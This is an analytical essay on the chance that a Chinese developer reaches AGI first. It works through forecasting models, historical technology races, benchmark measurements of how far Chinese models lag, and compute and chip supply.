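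Let D be the date on which the first Chinese developer reaches AGI minus the date on which the first developer elsewhere does, in months. D is positive if China is later and negative if China is first. Nobody knows D in advance, but a forecaster can give it an expected value, m, and a spread, s. If D roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), then:

P(China first) = P(D < 0) = Φ(−m/s)

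The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. The values in this table are illustrations, not estimates of the real lag.

| Expected lag (m) | Spread (s) | −m/s | Chance that China is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | −0.67 | 25% |
| 4 months | 3 months | −1.33 | 9% |
| 8 months | 6 months | −1.33 | 9% |

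The spread s is a standard deviation, so D has about a two-in-three chance of falling within s months of m. The probability depends only on the ratio of m to s, so halving the spread has the same effect as doubling the lag. Two people who agree that China is four months behind can therefore publish forecasts of 25% and 9% if the second assumes half the spread of the first.

The formula also works in reverse, giving the lag or spread that a published forecast implies. With an expected lag of four months, a 5% to 10% chance that China is first requires a spread of only 2.4 to 3.1 months. With a spread of six months, the same forecast requires an expected lag of about eight to ten months. The AI Futures Project expects China to be three to six months behind through 2028 but doesn't publish a spread. With a spread of six months, its range would give China a 16% to 31% chance, which is hard to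 reconcile with the title "Why America Wins". For China's chance to fall below 5% at the middle of that range, the spread would have to be under 2.7 months.

### What the spread stands for

The spread, s, measures uncertainty about the gap between the two sides' dates, which can be much smaller than the uncertainty about either date. Suppose a forecaster's standard deviation for each side's date is five years. If the two dates were independent, s would be about 85 months, and a four-month lag would leave China with a 48% chance of being first. But the dates are correlated, because if AGI turns out to be harder than expected, it will be harder for everyone, and when one side finds a better method, the other usually learns of it. For s to be six months, the correlation has to be 0.995. A correlation that high is what one would expect if Chinese developers stay only months behind American ones.

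Anything that could change the gap between the two sides belongs in s. The present lag is uncertain because laboratories keep their best models private, and it may grow or shrink before either side reaches AGI. The test for AGI may depend on abilities that today's comparisons leave out. One side may also get stuck on the last obstacle while the other avoids it. Independent uncertainties add as squares, so if each of these four is three months, s is √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9), or six months, not twelve.

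Getting stuck can delay a programme for a long time. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how German and British physicists mismeasured graphite and wrongly concluded that it would not work in a reactor. The Americans later corrected the British, but the Germans never found the mistake and had to rely on heavy water, which was scarce and whose supply the Allies kept sabotaging. Nobody comparing the two programmes in 1940 could have included that error in the expected lag.

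The real distribution may not be symmetrical like a bell curve. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that advances both through its own research and by learning from the leader, which is called diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining capability gap each month, about 11% in Gan's illustrative numbers. It provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, but a smaller share as the gap narrows. If the leader stopped, a follower six months behind would therefore need twelve months to catch up. A follower with the same lag but as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

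In this model, a follower can get close to the leader by copying but cannot overtake it that way. If Chinese developers owe most of their progress to diffusion, Φ(−m/s) overstates their chance of being first, and a six-month American delay would not cancel a six-month lag, because they would slow down as they ran out of things to copy. Their ability to make progress without American models to learn from therefore matters as much as the lag.

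### The earliest of several rivals

China has to beat every other developer, so the rival date in D is the earliest of several. Suppose that each laboratory's date has a standard deviation of four months, that the dates are independent, and that each Chinese laboratory's expected date is four months after each American laboratory's.

| Chinese laboratories | American laboratories | Chance that China is first |
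|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24% |
| 1 | 3 | 7% |
| 3 | 3 | 17% |

With three American laboratories, one is likely to finish earlier than expected. The earliest of their three dates comes on average 3.4 months before the date expected of any one of them, so the Chinese laboratory is on average 7.4 months behind the first American one. Two more Chinese laboratories would give China the same 3.4-month gain, but its chance of being first would remain below 24%, because the earliest of three dates varies less than a single date does, which makes the country that is behind less likely to finish first.

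Laboratories in the same country share suppliers, staff and ideas, so their luck is not independent, and the real effect of having more of them is smaller. Raschka's three-month lag also already compares China with the earliest rival at each level, so subtracting another 3.4 months for the number of American laboratories would count that effect twice.

### If AGI depends on a breakthrough

The basic calculation suits a race in which both sides make steady progress along the same road. AGI might instead need a new idea that could come to any laboratory in any month. In that case it is more natural to give each side a constant rate, r, at which it finds the idea:

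P(China first) = r(China) ÷ [r(China) + r(rivals)]

If China's rate is 3% a year and its rivals' rates add up to 12%, China's chance of being first is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. This model adds the rates of separate laboratories, so it needs no correction for the number of rivals.

A short head start matters little here. Suppose both sides have a rate of 10% a year, but China needs four months before it could find the idea. Its rivals have only about a 3% chance of finding it in those months, so China's chance of being first falls from 50% to 48%. In the basic calculation, the same four-month lag with a spread of three months gave China a 9% chance.

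The rates are hard to choose. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about five times as much AI compute as China in 2024. If rates were proportional to compute, China would have a one-in-six chance, or 17%. But research probably has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the pace. By that rule, five times the compute gives about 2.2 times the pace, which raises China's chance to 31%. Neither figure accounts for differences in talent, or for an idea leaking before its inventor can use it.

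The steady improvement of language models makes the first kind of race look more likely. A forecaster who expects them to stall should give more weight to the second kind, and so should usually give China a better chance.

### Weighting scenarios

A single bell curve also copes badly with events that would change the whole race, such as a war, the theft of a leading model or a long American pause. It is easier to estimate China's chance with and without a disruption, then weight the two answers by how likely each case is. If there is an 80% chance of an ordinary race, in which China's chance is 9%, and a 20% chance of a disrupted one, in which it is 40%, then:

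P(China first) = 0.80 × 9% + 0.20 × 40% = 7.2% + 8.0% ≈ 15%

These numbers are also illustrations. More than half of the total comes from the disruption scenario, which probably won't happen. Raising the chance of disruption from 20% to 30% would bring the forecast to about 18%, and lowering it to 10% would bring it to about 12%. A forecaster could measure today's lag perfectly and still be wrong by several points because of a poor guess about disruption.

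The 40% is questionable because people who imagine a disruption tend to picture one that helps the underdog. Some disruptions would hurt China more, such as a sudden loss of access to foreign chips.

Both scenarios also assume that China is trying to win. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubted that any race to AGI was under way. A country that is content to follow might stay a few months behind indefinitely, since following costs less. If China is content to follow in half of the ordinary scenario, and its chance of being first in that half is 3%, its overall chance falls from 15% to 13%. The drop is small because the ordinary scenario contributed little to the 15%.

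### How news should move the estimate

Bayes' rule says how far new evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if China will be first) ÷ P(evidence if it will not)

A 15% chance is odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176. Evidence that is three times as likely if China will be first as if it will not triples the odds to 0.529, which is a probability of 0.529 ÷ 1.529, or about 35%.

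Few events justify a ratio of three. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of a web development leaderboard in July, it was only weak evidence that China was about to take the lead, because a follower a few months behind will top some list whenever it releases a model shortly before its rivals do. If such an episode has a 90% chance in futures where China wins and a 60% chance in the others, the ratio is 1.5, and the estimate rises from 15% to 21%.

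A Chinese developer that led on broad measures for six months would be much better evidence, since it would have to stay ahead through several American releases. Suppose the chance of such a lead by the end of 2028 is 45% if China will be first and 15% if it will not. Seeing one would then raise the forecast to 35%, and reaching 2029 without one would lower it to 10%. People who update only on dramatic news will see their forecasts drift upwards, because they never lower them when months pass without such news.

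News about chips could also justify a large ratio, depending on when the forecaster expects AGI. If the AI Futures Project is right that weak export controls would nearly erase the American lead by 2030, a collapse in enforcement would be strong evidence for someone who expects AGI in 2033 but weak evidence for someone who expects it next year. In the group's scenario, China also gathers most of its AI chips into one national project, which has 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company. Outsiders might not hear of such a merger in time, but if confirmed it might justify a ratio of two or three, because a government content to follow would have little reason to attempt it.

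Some evidence weakens on inspection. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, early reports put its training cost at about $6 million, which suggested that Chinese methods were far ahead. The AI Futures Project prefers a later figure of about $1.6 billion. The lower figure covers only the final training run of the underlying model, while the higher one covers the company's spending on hardware. A forecaster who tripled their odds of China being first because of the early reports should have reversed most of that increase.

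Related pieces of evidence also need care because they can be counted more than once. If one strong model tops three similar benchmarks, the results are mostly one fact about that model, yet multiplying the odds by three for each result would raise the forecast from 15% to 83%. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which concrete, observable events will trigger a reassessment. A forecaster who also writes down the ratio for each possible event before it happens is less likely to inflate it in the excitement afterwards.

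### Whether a later date favours China

Many people who expect AGI late give China a better chance because they think a present lead is weak evidence of who will be first many years from now. The basic calculation partly supports this. Suppose China now lags by four months, with a measurement uncertainty of two months, and each year adds random changes with a standard deviation of four months. The variances add, so after t years the standard deviation of the lag, in months, is s = √(4 + 16t). The table compares three possible trends in the expected lag.

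| AGI arrives in | Spread (s) | Lag stays at 4 months | Lag grows by 2 months a year | Lag shrinks by half a month a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5 months | 19% | 9% | 22% |
| 4 years | 8.2 months | 31% | 7% | 40% |
| 9 years | 12.2 months | 37% | 4% | 52% |

If China's expected lag stays the same, a later arrival of AGI raises its chance of being first, but only because the outcome becomes less certain. That effect alone can never raise the chance above 50%, and the limit is lower if other countries join the race. If the lag is growing, a later arrival lowers China's chance. The claim that later dates favour China therefore depends mostly on how the lag changes over time.

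The spread might not keep growing, either. In Gan's model, a follower that falls further behind has more to copy, which narrows the gap. An American company that lost the lead would presumably copy China in the same way. If this keeps s near six months, a constant four-month lag gives China about a 25% chance of being first, whichever year AGI arrives.

Arguments about the trend mostly concern resources. The AI Futures Project expects China to gain in the 2030s from making more of its own chips and from its advantage in energy. But *China-AI forecasts* doubts that China will become rich, and if that is right, the extra years may not help it.

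Forecasters have said little about this directly. In October 2025, 17 forecasters gave a 25% chance on Metaculus' *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024). That is well above the 5% to 10% implied for China being first to AGI, which fits the idea that China's position will improve. However, the question resolves Yes in ambiguous cases, and the largest model may not be the most capable.

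The forecast then takes another weighted average, this time over when AGI arrives. Suppose two forecasters both give China a 10% chance if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and a 30% chance if it arrives later. The one who puts 80% on the early date gets 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%. The one who puts 20% on it gets 26%, and the difference comes only from their disagreement about when AGI will arrive. By the same reasoning, anyone who believes that later dates favour China should have lowered China's chance a little when the Metaculus median for strong AGI moved from 2033 to 2030 during 2026.

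### Past technology races

Past technology races provide a check on these invented numbers. Ord takes the dates of six Cold War technologies from a table in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which also gives the approximate gap between the first country and the second. In all six races, the first two countries were the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
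|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
| Person in space | 1961 | 1961 (first) | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months |

The Soviet Union, which had the smaller economy, won two of the six, which would suggest a base rate of 33% for the weaker side, but the count depends on definitions. The missile dates in the table are for weapons ready for use. If they were for the first successful full-range flight, the Soviet Union would have won by about 15 months, and each side would have three wins. The gap for the first person in space grows from one month to ten if the flight has to reach orbit. The 36-month fusion gap ends with the Soviet test of 1955 because the Soviet bomb of 1953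 got most of its energy from fission.

Half of the historical gaps were three years or longer, but with m = 4 and s = 6, a gap of more than a year has only about a 10% chance. A spread of six months could therefore be too small. If s were 35 months, roughly the typical size of the historical gaps, a four-month lag would give China a 45% chance. But much of the length of those gaps was predictable. By 1943 the United States was spending far more on the bomb than anyone else, so a well-informed observer would have expected a long Soviet lag, and that expected lag belongs in m rather than s. Ideas about AI also spread much faster than bomb designs did.

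The race to build the atomic bomb shows how little an early lead can mean. In 1940 Soviet intelligence spied on Germany first because it thought the Germans were the most likely to succeed. In 1941 Britain was ahead in theory, and the head of the American programme had filed away the main British report without showing it to his scientists. The American government did not fully commit until September 1942. It then spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. An observer ranking the programmes in 1941 would probably have put the United States, which succeeded four years later, second or third.

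The history of the bomb also supports Gan's view of copying. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages of American and British documents, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ord reports common estimates that this saved the Soviet Union one to two years, but it still finished four years after the United States. Ord guesses that key ideas would leak from even a very secure AI project within about two months to two years. Leaks that fast would keep a rival close, but it would need something of its own to get ahead.

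China has overtaken a rival in this way before, between one nuclear milestone and the next. France tested a fission bomb in 1960, four years before China, but China had a fusion bomb in 1967, a year before France. Neither country was competing to be first in the world.

Sputnik, the first satellite, is the best-known upset, and it owed a good deal to American choices. In September 1956 a US Army rocket reached a height of almost 1,100 kilometres with a dummy top stage. With a working one, it could probably have put a satellite into orbit a year before the Soviet Union did. But the government had given the job to a different team, whose rocket was not ready. Once the Army had permission, it launched a satellite in less than three months. A forecaster who compared only the two countries' abilities would have missed that the United States was not hurrying.

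Six cases are too few for a reliable base rate. Even if they were independent, a standard 95% interval for two wins in six would run from about 4% to 78%. They are not independent, since the Soviet Union used versions of the same rocket for its missile, its satellite and its first cosmonaut.

The count is also biased because the cases are famous. People remember a technology as a race when two countries finished close together or when the favourite lost, so a list of famous races probably contains too many upsets. The table also leaves out failures, such as the German and Japanese attempts to build an atomic bomb during the war. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points to electricity, cars and computers, which changed the world without giving any country a lasting victory. They arrived gradually, as AGI may, and nobody can say to the month which country had them first.

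## How far Chinese models are behind

To calculate China's chance of being first, a forecaster needs an estimate of how far Chinese models lag. Measurements published in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of this variation comes from differences in method, including which tests analysts choose, which date they count as a model's release, and how close two scores must be to count as equal.

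### How to measure a lag

For each open-weight model's score, Raschka finds the first day a closed model had reached it. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, because the firm's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions. In spring 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*. By October the models had improved, but the index had become harder, so the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 55 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

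When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because a lag grows by one day every day until a Chinese developer releases something better, and then it drops. Lags measured on release days are therefore low points, and an average over all days is higher.

Raschka's other release-day figures for Chinese models are 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The series covers open-weight models from any country, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and Amazon's Ergo (175 days).

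Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights. The lag was only 52 days if counted from that date. The earlier date is better for a forecast about who will have AGI first.

Epoch AI has a separate series for the United States and China, based on its Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook the March 2023 version of GPT-4. By December 2025, when the data end, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, which implies a lag of about eight months.

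Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind closed models on average from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. Under a stricter rule that requires a higher score outright, the lag would be six months. On the index used for both estimates, open models were 8 points behind. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap equals about seven months of progress.

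### Kimi K3.1 Pro from October to December

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Willison noted that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so highly against the frontier before. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from its developer Moonshot AI, reports a smaller gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, with 65.7% for Kimi, 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who looked only at these numbers could have concluded that China was about to take the lead.

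About a month later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, which widened the gap from three points to ten even though Kimi had not become any worse. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points in early December, perhaps because Artificial Analysis had revised some scores.

Such swings are normal when the leaders release models often. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average. How far behind a Chinese model appears therefore depends heavily on who released a model last. The three-point and ten-point gaps are both consistent with a lag of two or three months on public tests.

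### Public and non-public tests

A developer can train a model on the questions of a public benchmark, or on very similar problems, which may raise the model's score more than its ability. A 2026 analysis compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open one. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Counting only Chinese open models made little difference to these gaps from July 2024 onwards.

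The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, found a similar contrast when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are some of the scores:

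| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
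| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

CAISI combines the results using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for an older American model with about the same ability as the Chinese one. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance.

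Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the hacking puzzles are public and the gap on them is large. Difficulty probably matters too. All three models score above 90% on the school mathematics test, which leaves little room for the best one to stand out. Many well-known public benchmarks have become this easy, so the gap on them would be small even if nobody had trained for them.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did better overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored about 42% and Opus 4.8 about 61%. Cloutier and colleagues used a different set of tests, mostly of agents, and also found that GLM-5.2 caught up with GPT-5.2 after six months.

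Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Some evaluators keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a badly configured host can lower the score. That does not explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and checked the setup by reproducing scores that the developers had published.

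Users' impressions mostly agree with the private tests. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) judges that Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American ones, and that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. They think this is partly because Anthropic has built better products around its model, an advantage that might not count in a test for AGI.

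### Lags in particular skills

A Chinese model can match the frontier in one skill and be far behind in another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that estimates of a six-to-12-month US lead had reassured American AI leaders and officials until Kimi K3 topped Arena's web development leaderboard in July.

A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint test of the same model's ability to attack computer systems. On tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi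 K3's Cyber Capabilities*). The results are preliminary and come from only a few tests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* converts such scores into a lag in months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the long attacks because it has fewer of them. But if Chinese models are generally further behind on long tasks, tests made of short questions will understate how far behind China is in developing AGI, which has to do whole jobs.

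Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more results from autumn 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber skills, and open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about IKEA furniture from photographs taken during assembly. The furniture result matters for definitions of AGI that include physical work. China's strength in building robots does not seem to have put its models ahead in understanding assembly, though the test involved no robots.

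### What a lag means in capability

METR, a research group that tests AI models mostly on software tasks, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a horizon of just under an hour. This was about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, which put Kimi more than eight months behind. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of more than two hours. METR does not appear to have published a horizon for any newer Chinese model, so one of the most useful measures of AI progress is a year out of date for China.

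METR reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model L months behind has a horizon 2^(L/3.6) times shorter. The factor is about 1.8 for a lag of 93 days (3.1 months) and 4.7 for a lag of eight months. If the leading model could complete tasks that take a person 24 hours, a model 93 days behind could complete tasks that take about 13 hours, and a model eight months behind could complete tasks that take about five.

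The conversion also shows that the difference in capability can grow while the lag in time stays the same. In March 2025, METR's long-run trend was for time horizons to double about every seven months. At that pace, a model 93 days behind had a horizon shorter by a factor of less than 1.4. Chinese developers now have to improve much faster than they did then just to stay three months behind.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

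The following table puts the main measurements in order of the period they describe.

| Source | Models and period | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model, 2023–2025 | Capabilities Index | 7 on average |
| METR | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Software tasks | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best open model, January–May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
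| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Four fields | About 6 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, April–June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November–December 2026 | Progress Index | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

The table's rows use different tests, so the shrinking lag they seem to show may not be real. Comparisons that use the same method over time are more informative, but they disagree. Raschka's figures for Chinese models fell from 130 days to 95 and then 64. AISI's range for cyber skills fell from 6–10 months for 2025 models to 4–7 months. But Epoch AI's average for open models rose from 3 months for 2023–2025 to 4 months in early 2026, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since.

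Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that the lag is shrinking. They divide recent history into eras, each beginning when an American laboratory produces a new kind of model, and find that open models have taken about half as long to catch up in each new era. In the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

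That pattern depends on how they decide when a model has caught up. Raschka considers DeepSeek-R1 to have matched o1-preview, the frontier model of 130 days earlier. Cloutier and colleagues count the same gap as closed only when DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025, which doubles the time. Their method also measures how long a follower takes to match the *first* model of an era, and by then the leaders have usually released newer models. When GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5.

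The evidence is too mixed to support a strong trend in either direction. A forecaster could reasonably assume that the lag is constant, or perhaps shrinking slightly, because the newest Chinese models have done well. Interconnects calls it surprising that the closed laboratories' greater computing power has not widened the gap, but still predicts that they will pull ahead. It also predicts that Chinese open-weight laboratories will have trouble raising money, possibly from late 2026, and that their models will show the effects three to nine months later.

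### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these measurements leave out unreleased models, and American companies sometimes hold back their strongest ones for months. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after its training ended. They estimate that Anthropic's Mythos model might have finished training 114 days before the company released Fable, the public version of Mythos.

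The lag between laboratories depends on the delays on both sides:

lag between laboratories = lag between public models + American delay − Chinese delay

If Anthropic held back Fable 5.1 for 114 days and Moonshot held back Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30, the lag between the laboratories would be 52 + 114 − 30 = 136 days, or about four and a half months instead of less than two. Both delays are guesses for these particular models. If both companies waited equally long, the public figure of 52 days would be right. Chinese developers probably wait less, since they need to show progress to compete for users and investors, but there is little public evidence about their delays.

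Leaving out closed Chinese models creates the opposite bias. Raschka compares only open-weight Chinese models with the frontier, so his figure would overstate China's lag if Alibaba or ByteDance had a better model that it kept closed. In spring 2026 this made little difference on Epoch AI's index, where Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The omission could matter more if Chinese companies stop publishing their best models.

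The evaluators also have interests that could bias their results. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all have commercial reasons to choose tests on which they do well. CAISI belongs to the department that runs American export controls, so it might want to show that the controls are working, or that China is close enough to justify stricter ones. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, which offers some protection against bias, and British and private evaluators have found similar lags in cyber skills. CAISI has also published results that favour China. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, whereas NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had reported that DeepSeek was behind on cost as well as performance.

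### Where the "3 percent" gap comes from

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported that China's top models were only about 3% behind American ones, the smallest gap on record. China Daily credits the figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the American company Bloomberg, which put the gap at 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The article does not explain what the percentage measures.

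In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a similar figure, 2.7%, from Stanford University's annual AI Index. The two figures must measure different things, because Bloomberg Intelligence still put the gap at 9% in May.

A percentage gap means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 5% behind the leader in October (3 points out of 58) and 15% behind after Fable 5.2 came out (10 points out of 65). On the Progress Index in December, it was 8% behind Fable 5.2, with 337 points to Fable's 368.

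The problem is worse with the Arena ratings that Stanford used to calculate its percentage gap in the 2025 edition, because they have no natural zero. A 40-point lead over a model rated 1,500 is 2.7%. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the lead would fall to 1.6%, but users would still prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who said that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind afterwards. An estimate in months is more useful to a forecaster, and Zhang's recent figure is close to Raschka's.

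### Readings that would change the estimate

It seems reasonable to expect Chinese laboratories to be about six months behind American ones in late 2026. On the private and cyber tests, China's spring and summer models were mostly six to eight months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably reduced that lag somewhat, but American delays in releasing models probably add some of it back. With the six-month spread used earlier, a six-month lag gives China a 16% chance of being first.

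The most useful new evidence would be a private test of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If CAISI found it as capable as Fable 5.1, most of the case for a lag longer than three months would disappear. If it were only as capable as GPT-5.5, which came out six months before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the estimate could stay the same. A METR time horizon for a current Chinese model would be almost as useful, especially since Chinese models may be weak at long tasks.

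Forecasters can also watch how long a Chinese model takes to match Fable 5.2's score of 368 on the Progress Index. Fable 5.2 was leading by mid-November, so a match by mid-February 2027 would mean a lag of about three months, and a match in July about eight. A closed Chinese model that clearly beat the best open one would also lower the estimated lag, because it would show that measurements based on open weights had left out China's best work.

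A change in the public lag may reflect only a change in when companies release their models. If American companies began to hold back new models for longer, Chinese models would appear to catch up even if the gap between the laboratories' private systems stayed the same. Earlier American releases would have the opposite effect. Forecasters should therefore check whether release delays have changed before treating a shorter public lag as Chinese progress.

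## Computing power and chips

Chinese laboratories are about six months behind, and the usual reason to expect that lag to grow is their shortage of chips. The main argument against China being first has three premises:

1. The developer with the most compute will reach AGI first.
2. American and allied companies make the best AI chips, and far more of them than China can make.
3. Export controls will keep most of those chips away from Chinese developers until AGI arrives.

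If the claims about chips, export controls and compute are all true, an American laboratory should be first to artificial general intelligence. The claim about chips is hard to dispute. The one about export controls is less certain, because Washington has changed them several times, and the one about compute is only partly right.

### How much compute each country has

Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Stanford HAI (2026), an AI institute at Stanford University, estimates that the world total has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, to 17.1 million. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures compute by the electricity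 it uses, puts China's share at about 11% and assumes it will rise to 15% by 2031.

Each country's chips are split among developers, so the distribution within each country matters too. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is about as much as all the companies in China had combined, not counting what they rented abroad. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and many others share China's tenth of the world's AI compute, and they need much of it to serve customers.

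Individual data centres also differ greatly in capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would be 12% of Colossus 2's present capacity.

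Chinese companies also have less money for chips. Epoch AI finds that six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Alibaba and Tencent can pay for chips with money from their other businesses, but a start-up like Moonshot cannot. Even without export controls, China would probably have less compute than the United States for some years.

### Why Huawei cannot match Nvidia

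Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia in 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
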